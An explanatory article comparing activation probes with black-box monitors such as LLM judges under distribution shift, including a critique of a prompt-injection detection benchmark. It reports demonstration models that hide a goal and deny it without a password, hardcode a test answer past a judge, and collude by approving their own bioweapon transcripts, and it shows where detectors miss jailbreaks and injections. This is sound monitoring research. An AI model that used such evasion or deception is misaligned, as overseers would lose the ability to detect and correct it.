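# Activation probes versus black-box baselines under distribution shift

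## What is an activation probe, and what is it compared with?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers and developers train probes to sort text, or the model's own behaviour, into two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests, true and false statements, or honest and deceptive answers. Black-box baselines do the same tasks without using activations, for instance by giving the text to a second language model with an instruction to classify it. Which approach is better depends heavily on how well each works on data unlike its training data, because a monitor in daily use receives requests that nobody anticipated.

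The running example is a company that operates a chatbot and wants to flag harmful requests. It has several thousand labeled past requests and access to its model's internals.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's running vector, known as the residual stream. An activation is the value of this vector at a given layer and token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each, so a 50-token request produces 4,000 activations.

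In models of this type, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole request.

Building a probe requires choosing a layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which the model's actions could have serious consequences. They chose layer 31 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the training set and scoring on the rest.

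Probes were used on image-recognition networks before they were used on language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of such networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which can take measurements in many places without affecting what they measure. They also pointed out that a layer cannot add information about the input, but it can change how easily a simple classifier extracts the information already there.

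### From an activation to a score

The standard probe is linear. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A squashing function, the sigmoid, converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1 where one is needed. A linear probe that uses the whole activation in this way is a dense probe.

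Logistic regression fits w and b to labelled activations by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The problem is convex, so the optimisation cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But with 8,192 weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe can easily memorise its training set, so practitioners usually add a second penalty on large weights.

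The difference of means needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the harmful requests, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The constant b can come afterwards from a small logistic regression, as in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024).

These two recipes can give quite different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why with a hypothetical case that also applies to the chatbot. Suppose some requests in the training set have an urgent tone and others do not, independently of whether they are harmful, and the model represents urgency along a direction that partly overlaps with the direction for harm. Urgency averages out in the two class means, so their difference still points along the harm direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from urgency, because the tilted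 direction separates the training examples better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the logistic-regression direction a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read.

The tilt depends on how features vary in the training data. Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. They do this only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and otherwise use the plain difference.

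### From many tokens to one score

A request has many tokens but the company wants one verdict, so the probe also needs a pooling rule. For example, a linear probe might give the six tokens of a request the scores −2, −1, 4, 0, −1 and −2, where only the third token looks alarming. In the table, n is the number of tokens and hᵢ is the activation at token i.

| Pooling rule | Formula (leaving out b) | Score in the example |
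|---|---|---|
| Last token | w·hₙ | −2 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ w·hᵢ | −0.33 |
| Maximum | largest w·hᵢ | 4 |
| Attention | Σ aᵢ (v·hᵢ), with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·hᵢ) | 2.44, if the third token has weight 0.7 and the others 0.06 each |

Last-token pooling works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to the final position. The mean uses every token but dilutes one alarming phrase in a long harmless text. The maximum avoids this dilution, but a single misleading word can produce a high score. An attention probe learns two vectors instead of one, with q determining how much each token counts and v determining its score. The example assumes that v gives the same token scores as w. All these rules start from the same activations, and for a linear probe, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores.

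### Sparse autoencoders and the probes built on them

The individual entries of an activation seldom mean anything recognisable, and so a dense probe's weights are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites the activation in other terms. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give its two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

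ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list f, in which the function σ sets nearly all entries to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild h from the few that remain. Each entry of f is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

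The method uses no labels. Researchers hope individual latents will match concepts a person can name, such as weapons or medical advice.

Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training computation to produce the more than 400 SAEs they released for Google's Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and a million latents. The company in the example would need to train its own only if nobody had published an SAE for its model.

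An SAE probe is a classifier on f instead of h. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) encoded the last-token activation of every training example and kept the k latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They then trained a k-sparse probe, which is a logistic regression on those k values with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. They chose k = 16 for probes that a person can inspect and k = 128 for performance. Inspection relies on descriptions of the latents written by another language model, which can be wrong. For example, one latent that picked out Italian places was labeled as being about the names of researchers.

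### The black-box baselines

The simplest baseline is a logistic regression on word counts. It learns which words are more frequent in harmful requests, but nothing about their order or context. It is useful mainly for checking the data, because a high score means that vocabulary alone predicts the label. McKenzie and colleagues used such a classifier to clean their training set, removing examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" had too much influence.

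A more sophisticated baseline uses a text embedding. A separate model, often a small one, converts the whole request into one vector, and a logistic regression classifies that vector. The vector is technically an activation too, but it comes from a different model than the one being monitored, and anyone who has the text can compute it.

Fine-tuning changes the classifying model itself. McKenzie and colleagues took language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, replaced the final layer that predicts the next token with a linear classification layer, and trained the whole network on the same examples they used to train their probes.

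An LLM judge is a language model given an instruction such as "classify this conversation as high-stakes or low-stakes". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes the judge's written answer as the verdict. McKenzie and colleagues instead give the judge two possible continuations, one for each verdict, and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. This produces a graded score and avoids the problem of judges refusing to answer. A judge needs no training labels in principle, but someone has to choose the prompt's wording, and McKenzie and colleagues used labelled examples from the development portions of their evaluation datasets to pick among four prompts for each judge.

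The last two baselines use the monitored model's own outputs. One is to ask the model whether a request is harmful or, when its own behaviour is being monitored, whether its last answer was correct. The other uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Marks and Tegmark showed a model a few labelled statements followed by a new one, then subtracted the probability of "FALSE" from that of "TRUE". They set the cut-off for this difference so that half of all statements counted as true.

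| Method | Access | Labelled examples | Computation per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | Activations of the monitored model | For training | Tiny, if the model is already running |
| SAE probe | Activations and an SAE for that layer | For the probe, none for the SAE | One pass through the SAE's encoder |
| Word counts | Text | For training | Negligible |
| Text embedding | Text | For training | One pass through an embedding model |
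| Fine-tuned classifier | Text | For training | One pass through the classifier |
| LLM judge | Text | None, or some for choosing the prompt | One pass through the judge, plus any written answer |
| Model's answer about itself | Permission to query the model | None, or some for choosing the prompt | One extra query |
| Output probabilities | Token probabilities | None, or some for the cut-off | Nothing extra, or one extra query |

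A probe needs far less computation than a judge model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 16 billion for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 140 billion for one with 70 billion. The estimate assumes that the large model has already produced the activations while answering the user. This holds for a company that monitors its own chatbot. An outsider who wants to classify old conversations must first run the large model over all of them, which removes most of the probe's advantage. The gap in training time is much smaller. Their probes took up to two hours to train on one GPU, once the activations had been stored, and fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took about two hours on a newer GPU.

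### Scores and thresholds

The company flags a request when its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the probe gives four harmful requests the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four harmless ones 7, 4, 2 and 0. With a threshold of 5, it catches three of the four harmful requests, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would reduce the FPR to zero, but the probe would then catch only half of the harmful requests.

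AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here the harmful request scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the harmless request usually scores higher.

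A probe can still rank requests well after its threshold has stopped working. Suppose that on a new kind of request every score rises by 4. The order is the same and the AUROC is still 0.81, but with the threshold at 5 the probe now flags three of the four harmless requests. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy for comparing probes, partly because no single threshold suits both familiar and unfamiliar data. The same problem is a reason to evaluate a monitor on more than AUROC before deploying it.

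The FPR matters even more when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, an FPR of 1% produces 999 false alarms, and at least 90% of flags will be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues therefore report both AUROC and the share of positive cases that each method catches at an FPR of 1%.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. A change of topic seems the mildest kind. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, studied probes for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They trained the probes on claims about topics such as cities, companies and Spanish vocabulary, and tested them on arithmetic.

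The format can also change while the topic stays the same. Single questions may become conversations with several turns, or English may become French, as in some of the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. Length is a separate problem, because a harmful sentence may appear in a document of many thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested on long inputs but left them out of the training data, because including them increased the resources needed for training more than tenfold.

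A new source means someone or something else wrote the text. Training sets are often synthetic. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o write their training examples and tested mostly on text from real users and medical records. Attackers are a special case because they change their wording to get past the monitor.

A new behaviour is a larger shift, because the positive class itself changes. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe was trained on pairs in which the assistant's words were identical and only the instruction to be honest or deceptive differed. In one of their tests, the model plays a character with a motive to lie, and the answer itself is honest or false. Following an instruction to deceive and giving a false answer in character both count as deception, but whether a model represents them in the same way is an open question.

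Real tests usually combine these shifts. When McKenzie and colleagues move from GPT-4o's synthetic prompts to a public set of human conversations with an assistant, the source, number of turns and typical length can all change at once, so we can't tell from a fall in AUROC which change caused it.

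## Why might a probe generalize better than a classifier that sees only text, or worse?

Suppose most of the harmful requests in the company's training set mention weapons or drugs. A user asks, in polite everyday language, how to tell when a neighbour's house is empty and which windows open quietly from outside. The request contains almost no words that a word-count classifier trained on that set would link to harm. A probe might still flag it, because the probe reads activations from the chatbot's model after the model has interpreted the request. If the model represents an intention to harm someone in much the same way whatever the wording, a simple rule like w·h + b that fits the weapons requests will also fit the burglary request.

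The main reason to expect probes to generalise well is that the model may represent a concept the same way across different kinds of text. For this to help, the model must have that shared representation, and the probe must learn it instead of something that merely accompanied it in the training set.

### The information argument

Activations contain nothing about a request that is not already in its text. Let X be the text, Y the label and g(X) the activations, where g stands for the model's computation. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory,

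I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

for any function g. This is the formal version of the point Alain and Bengio made about layers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that for BERT, an early language model from Google, the two sides are equal. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the computation has lost nothing.

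For a label that depends only on the text, such as whether a request is harmful, a probe has no information that a text classifier lacks. In practice, it may be at a disadvantage, because it usually reads a single layer and reduces many tokens to one score.

Mutual information ignores effort, though. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. Formally, these contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but it is of no use to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of classifiers that a reader is able to use:

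I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) and H_V(Y) are the lowest average cross-entropies that any classifier in V can reach with and without X. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but processing the input can increase it if V contains only linear classifiers. The layers of a language model can therefore make information easier for a linear probe to use, as decryption does for someone reading the messages. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a reader who has to learn from a limited number of examples.

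The gain from using activations can be small. Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. It did slightly worse in the other six, which would be impossible with perfect probes, and the researchers attribute this to limited training data.

A probe's easier access to a model's interpretation of the text also matters much less when the competitor is an LLM judge or a fine-tuned classifier, because these interpret the text in their own layers. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter chatbot may still benefit from the chatbot interpreting the request better than an 8-billion-parameter judge can, but that advantage disappears when the judge is the same size as the chatbot.

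Usable information is also defined for a single distribution. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating it from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the examples come from the distribution of interest. The theory doesn't guarantee that the classifier that makes the best use of this year's requests will work on next year's.

### Labels about the text and labels about the model

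The argument changes when the label concerns the model itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies statements that a model believes to be false and sorts them by the information needed to label them. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the transcript, such as when tool output shows that a test failed but the model tells the user it passed. Anyone with the transcript can label it. Labelling an introspective falsehood also requires knowing something about the model. In the paper's clearest example, two models give the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was trained to have that goal, so only that model is lying.

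A text classifier must give identical transcripts the same score, so its AUROC on pairs of identical transcripts with different labels is exactly 0.5, however powerful it is. Activations are a function g(X, θ) of the text X and the model's weights θ, so they can differ between models even when the text is the same. The data processing inequality therefore does not limit a probe to the information in the text.

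*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a general version of this point. A monitor's input settles a claim only if the claim is true of every computation that could have produced that input. Adding activations to a transcript rules out some of these computations, so a monitor that reads both can settle claims that the transcript left open. A monitor that reads only activations can do worse than a transcript reader on questions about the text, because an activation need not encode every detail. This argument concerns what an ideal reader could conclude, and leaves out how easily a monitor can access the information.

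Many practical cases fall in between. If a company has one chatbot, the weights are fixed, and a text classifier can learn from past errors that the model often fails at, for instance, long multiplications. To do this well in general, the classifier would have to infer from the text alone what the model does and doesn't know. A probe has more direct access to that, if the model represents it at all. But even a perfect probe of this kind would detect what the model believes, which can be wrong. By the definition Hollinsworth and colleagues use, a true statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false.

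### The case that black-box monitoring has structural limits

Access to the model's internals should matter most for detecting deception. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that black-box monitoring for deception has structural flaws. Hollinsworth and colleagues also work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

One flaw is that a judge has to be both capable and trustworthy. The team built a model that gives accurate safety verdicts on nearly all transcripts but always approves its own transcripts about developing bioweapons, which it recognises without labels. Weaker judges are easier to trust but easier to fool. Another of the team's models solved a programming problem by hardcoding the answer to the one test case, and added a dubious justification. Llama-3.1-8B, as the judge, accepted the solution even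 after being explicitly warned about hardcoding.

The other main flaw of a text-only classifier is that the evidence may not be in the text. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless the user gives a password, so a judge that questions the model gets only convincing denials.

A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors, and it doesn't require a second, stronger model. The FAR.AI team also argues that a model that keeps up a false story across many situations probably has to represent the truth it is concealing. This is plausible but unproven. The team grants that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex to questions like "Are you misaligned?", which might leave nothing for a probe to find.

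The demonstrations use models built to fail, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The "incidentally" model is also less of a problem for black-box methods than it seems, because a judge could read a few dozen of its ordinary physics answers and notice the word in all of them. Text monitoring is useless only when the behaviour never appears in any text the judge sees.

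The FAR.AI team concedes that a probe can pick out the wrong representation, and that an LLM judge's broad knowledge may help it generalise to new data better than a linear probe that starts from random weights. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, adds that deception benchmarks contain very different kinds of deception, which makes a universal probe hard to build.

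### Noise, spurious cues and true signal

In a March 2025 research update on whether SAE probes generalise better than dense ones, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team divide what a classifier can learn from its training set into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. This division helps explain how a probe ends up with the wrong representation.

Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, as when three of the harmful requests happen to mention Tuesday. A classifier that relies on it will fail on new requests, even from the same source. Spurious cues and true signal both predict the label throughout the original source, but only true signal predicts it elsewhere.

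More data reduces noise, and a held-out test set from the same source reveals it. Neither helps with a spurious cue, because the cue does predict the label in data from that source. With enough data, performance under distribution shift therefore depends on a method's inductive bias, meaning which patterns it tends to prefer among those that fit the training data. Smith and colleagues found a spurious cue in their own data. Some harmless examples were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a question mark was a good sign that a request was harmless.

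The information in activations could also make probes generalize worse. If activations preserve nearly everything about a text, they also preserve its format, topic and source, which may be easier to read with a linear probe than harmfulness. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features contribute to several probes' scores. The most informative feature for a sentiment probe was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, and apparently detected the kind of text. A truth probe relied partly on a feature that responds to proper names and academic institutions.

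Using a later layer, where representations should be more abstract, may not solve this. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of concept probes for image models, probes on later layers tended to be more accurate but were sometimes less aligned with the intended concept. Some highly accurate probes relied entirely on spurious correlations.

A probe can rely on a spurious cue even when the true signal separates the classes perfectly, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. When the classes are perfectly separable, logistic regression, if trained for long enough, approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose these examples have signal values of +1 and −1. A probe that uses only the signal puts them at distance 1 from the boundary. If their cue values are also +1 and −1, a probe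 that weights signal and cue equally puts them at distance √2. Training therefore favours the mixed probe, even though the signal alone already gives 100% accuracy. The cue has to agree with the label only on those few nearest examples. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary task classifiers, so training on text instead of activations doesn't avoid the problem.

### A worked example

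The following numbers are made up for illustration. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) use similar models to study spurious cues.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a signal and a cue. Harmful requests average +1 on the signal and +2 on the cue, and harmless ones average −1 and −2. Each coordinate also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the noise is the same in every direction, the best linear probe for the training data has weights w proportional to the difference of means, (2, 4). Only the direction of w matters, so we can use w = (1, 2), which gives a score of signal + 2 × cue.

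How well the scores separate the classes depends on

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation of the scores

Now draw one harmful and one harmless request at random. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

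where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

On the training data, the mean scores are 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and −5, and the standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. This gives d′ = 10/2.24 ≈ 4.47 and an AUROC of Φ(3.16), or 0.999. The table compares how the same probe performs when the cue changes with a probe that uses only the signal, which has d′ = 2.

| Test data | Average cue, harmful / harmless | d′ of trained probe | AUROC of trained probe | AUROC of signal-only probe |
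|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | +2 / −2 | 4.47 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Cue uninformative | 0 / 0 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Cue reversed | −2 / +2 | −2.68 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The last row shows how a classifier can score below chance. With the cue reversed, harmful requests have a mean score of 1 − 4 = −3 and harmless ones have a mean of +3. So d′ is negative, and Φ of a negative number is below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the probe separates the classes very well but scores harmless requests above harmful ones. Flipping the sign of its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.97, but the company would need labelled examples of the new requests to know that the sign should be flipped.

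On held-out requests from the original source, the trained probe would score 0.999 and the signal-only probe 0.92, so that test would favour the wrong probe here. But the trained probe, which uses the cue, does better than the signal-only probe as long as the cue keeps at least 31% of its original strength. Whether to use the cue therefore depends on how much the company expects it to weaken.

This example isn't specific to activations, since the two coordinates could also be word counts. The argument for probes is that the model's processing makes the signal stand out more relative to the cue. The next table shows the best probe for each of several signal strengths, with the cue kept at ±2 in training.

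| Signal means | AUROC, training | AUROC, cue uninformative | AUROC, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.998 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| ±1 | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| ±2 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The training scores are almost identical, but the results under shift are very different. If the model's layers strengthen the signal, the probe might generalize better, as in the bottom row, than a word-count classifier, as in the top row. If the layers strengthen the cue instead, the probe could easily generalize worse.

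An LLM judge's weights also can't pick up spurious cues from the company's training set, because nobody fits them to it. The company might use labelled examples to pick one of four prompts, but that leaves far less room for a spurious cue than fitting 8,192 weights. The judge resembles the signal-only probe, which does worse than the trained probe on familiar requests but better once the cue fails. It may do somewhat worse than this comparison suggests, because it can have spurious cues from pretraining, such as words that sound alarming. Its definition of "harmful" also comes from general usage and the prompt, and may not match the company's labels.

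## What does a fair test of generalization require?

Cross-validation, the usual test for a classifier, draws training and test examples from the same pool, so a probe can score well by using spurious cues found throughout that pool. To find out whether a probe generalizes, researchers need test data from a different source.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing uses existing datasets to test generalization. Researchers train on every dataset except one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this procedure to probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the study is a workshop paper, which usually gets lighter peer review than a main conference paper.

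### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, jailbreaks, and prompt injections. Jailbreaks use role play or similar framing to get around a model's safety training. Prompt injections are meant to replace the instructions a model is following, and they are indirect if the attacker hides them in material the model processes, such as an email or a tool's output. The benign prompts include office emails from the Enron corpus and ordinary questions and instructions. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, which leaves 17 rounds of testing.

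The main probe is a logistic regression on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test portions of six of the datasets. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, its AUROC fell to 0.912. AUROC fell about as much for the probe on Gemma-3-27B, and nearly twice as much for the probes on two smaller Qwen models.

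| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 AUROC, but the two scores printed for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. When Fomin held out SafeGuard, a mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy on it was 96.7%, against 97.9% on its official test portion. For Jayavibhav, another mixed set, the figures were 69.1% and 94.5%. Results also vary by model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, although both had looked nearly perfect in cross-validation. *False Sense of Security* (2025) likewise reports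 that probes for malicious inputs with over 98% accuracy in distribution lost between 15 and 99 percentage points out of distribution.

Fomin's LODO scores are probably a little too high, because the test data influenced some choices. For the three models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin picked the layer and token position with the best LODO accuracy. This choice can matter a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the main results use the final layer by default, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tried. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the benchmark's prompts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset. LODO doesn't eliminate the resulting leakage, contrary to what Fomin writes, because one copy stays in the training data when the dataset containing the other is left out. As Fomin says, removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

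The pooled AUROC could instead be too low. It compares a malicious prompt scored by one of the 17 probes with harmless prompts scored by the other 16. If the probes' scores are on slightly different scales, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own test set well. Fomin also gives separate AUROCs for the six datasets that contain both classes, and these range from 0.655 to 0.994.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

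Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. In a single-class dataset, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A probe can classify all 10,000 Enron emails correctly from their layout, without having learned anything about attacks.

Fomin trained a logistic regression to predict which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% on raw activations and 96.6% on SAE latents, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The source dataset is therefore an easy shortcut to learn, but this result alone doesn't prove that the probes for malicious prompts use it.

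Single-class datasets can also make LODO harsher than real use. When Enron is left out, most of the emails remaining in training are attacks. All of LLMail's emails are malicious, as is 95% of BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, code and tables. The probe may learn to associate emails with attacks, the reverse of what it would have learned from Enron. Accuracy on Enron was 82.6% under LODO, against 99.2% on its official test portion. A company training on its own traffic would have both harmless and malicious emails. But single-class data can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy gap averages 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA.

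Fomin next looked for individual latents that depend on one dataset. The measure is called coefficient retention:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of latent j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a latent has weight 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without the Enron emails, 0.3 without the password attacks, and about 2.0 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. A value near 1 means the weight doesn't depend on any single dataset. Fomin counts any latent with retention below 0.5 as a shortcut.

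By this standard, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were clearly more active on malicious prompts, so someone who checked only how often each latent was active would have trusted them.

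Low retention doesn't prove that a latent is spurious, though. A latent that responds to attempts to extract a password would lose most of its weight without the one password dataset, even if it responds to the right thing. When Fomin set the 14 shortcut latents to zero, the pooled AUROC moved by only 0.1 point, because other latents carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

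Seven standard fixes did not close the gap either. Domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that don't reveal the dataset, gained 0.4 points overall but was unstable between runs. Three ways of reweighting the training examples lost 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes changed nothing. Zeroing the 22 shortcut latents on Gemma gained 0.7 points.

The most informative failed repair deleted the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This lowered the overall score by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 on average. Results on individual datasets changed much more, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Apparently, some directions that identify the dataset also help to identify attacks, so deleting them removes both kinds of information. Fomin treats this as evidence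 of partial overlap rather than proof, and did only limited tuning of the repairs.

### Raw activations and SAE latents

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912 under LODO, against 0.838 for the SAE probe. The raw probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, but that doesn't explain the difference, since a raw probe on layer 27 was slightly more accurate than the one on layer 31.

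Much of the raw probe's lead in accuracy over the SAE probe comes from one dataset, BIPIA, where the raw probe classified 63.1% of prompts correctly and the SAE probe 26.1%. BIPIA is also the largest dataset, with 15,000 prompts. Without it, the raw probe's lead in average accuracy shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.4.

The order reverses on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE probe had 76.2% accuracy and the raw probe 68.3%. The threshold may explain this reversal. Fomin's LODO AUROC is slightly higher for Gemma (0.920) than for Llama, yet the raw probe's accuracy on Gemma is far below its 81.8% on Llama. A probe that ranks prompts well but classifies them badly usually has a badly chosen threshold, so the SAE probe's lead on Gemma could disappear with a better threshold.

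### The comparison with text-based detectors

Fomin also compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with three detectors that use only text. PromptGuard 2 is a fine-tuned 86-million-parameter classifier from Meta. LlamaGuard 3, also from Meta, is an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify conversations. The LLM judge is Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to answer SAFE or UNSAFE.

With the probe's threshold at 0.9, its FPR was 3.7%, close to LlamaGuard's 3.0%. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of harmful requests, which it was built to recognise, while the probe caught 64.7%. The probe caught a much larger share of jailbreaks and indirect injections. The next table shows the percentage of attacks caught when the probe's threshold is set separately for each comparison so that the FPRs match exactly. "Tool" refers to InjecAgent, whose format PromptGuard and LlamaGuard cannot process.

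| Detector | FPR | Harmful | Jailbreak | Indirect | Tool | Password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
| LLM judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |

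The paper claims in its list of contributions that the probe outperforms all three detectors on indirect injections at a matched false positive rate (FPR). But its table shows that PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of these injections, while the probe caught 20.5%. PromptGuard 2 also caught more jailbreaks and password attacks. At an FPR of 0.4%, the setting closest to what a busy chatbot needs, the probe led only on harmful requests.

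The probe's results on indirect and tool attacks also look better than they are. Fomin measured the FPR on the five all-benign datasets, which contain no harmless tool calls, so a detector that flagged every tool call would score 100% on InjecAgent without adding any false positives. BIPIA includes about 700 clean examples, and the probe's AUROC within that dataset is only 0.655. So the probe often distinguishes documents with injections from general-knowledge questions, but it is not much better than chance at distinguishing them from similar documents without injections.

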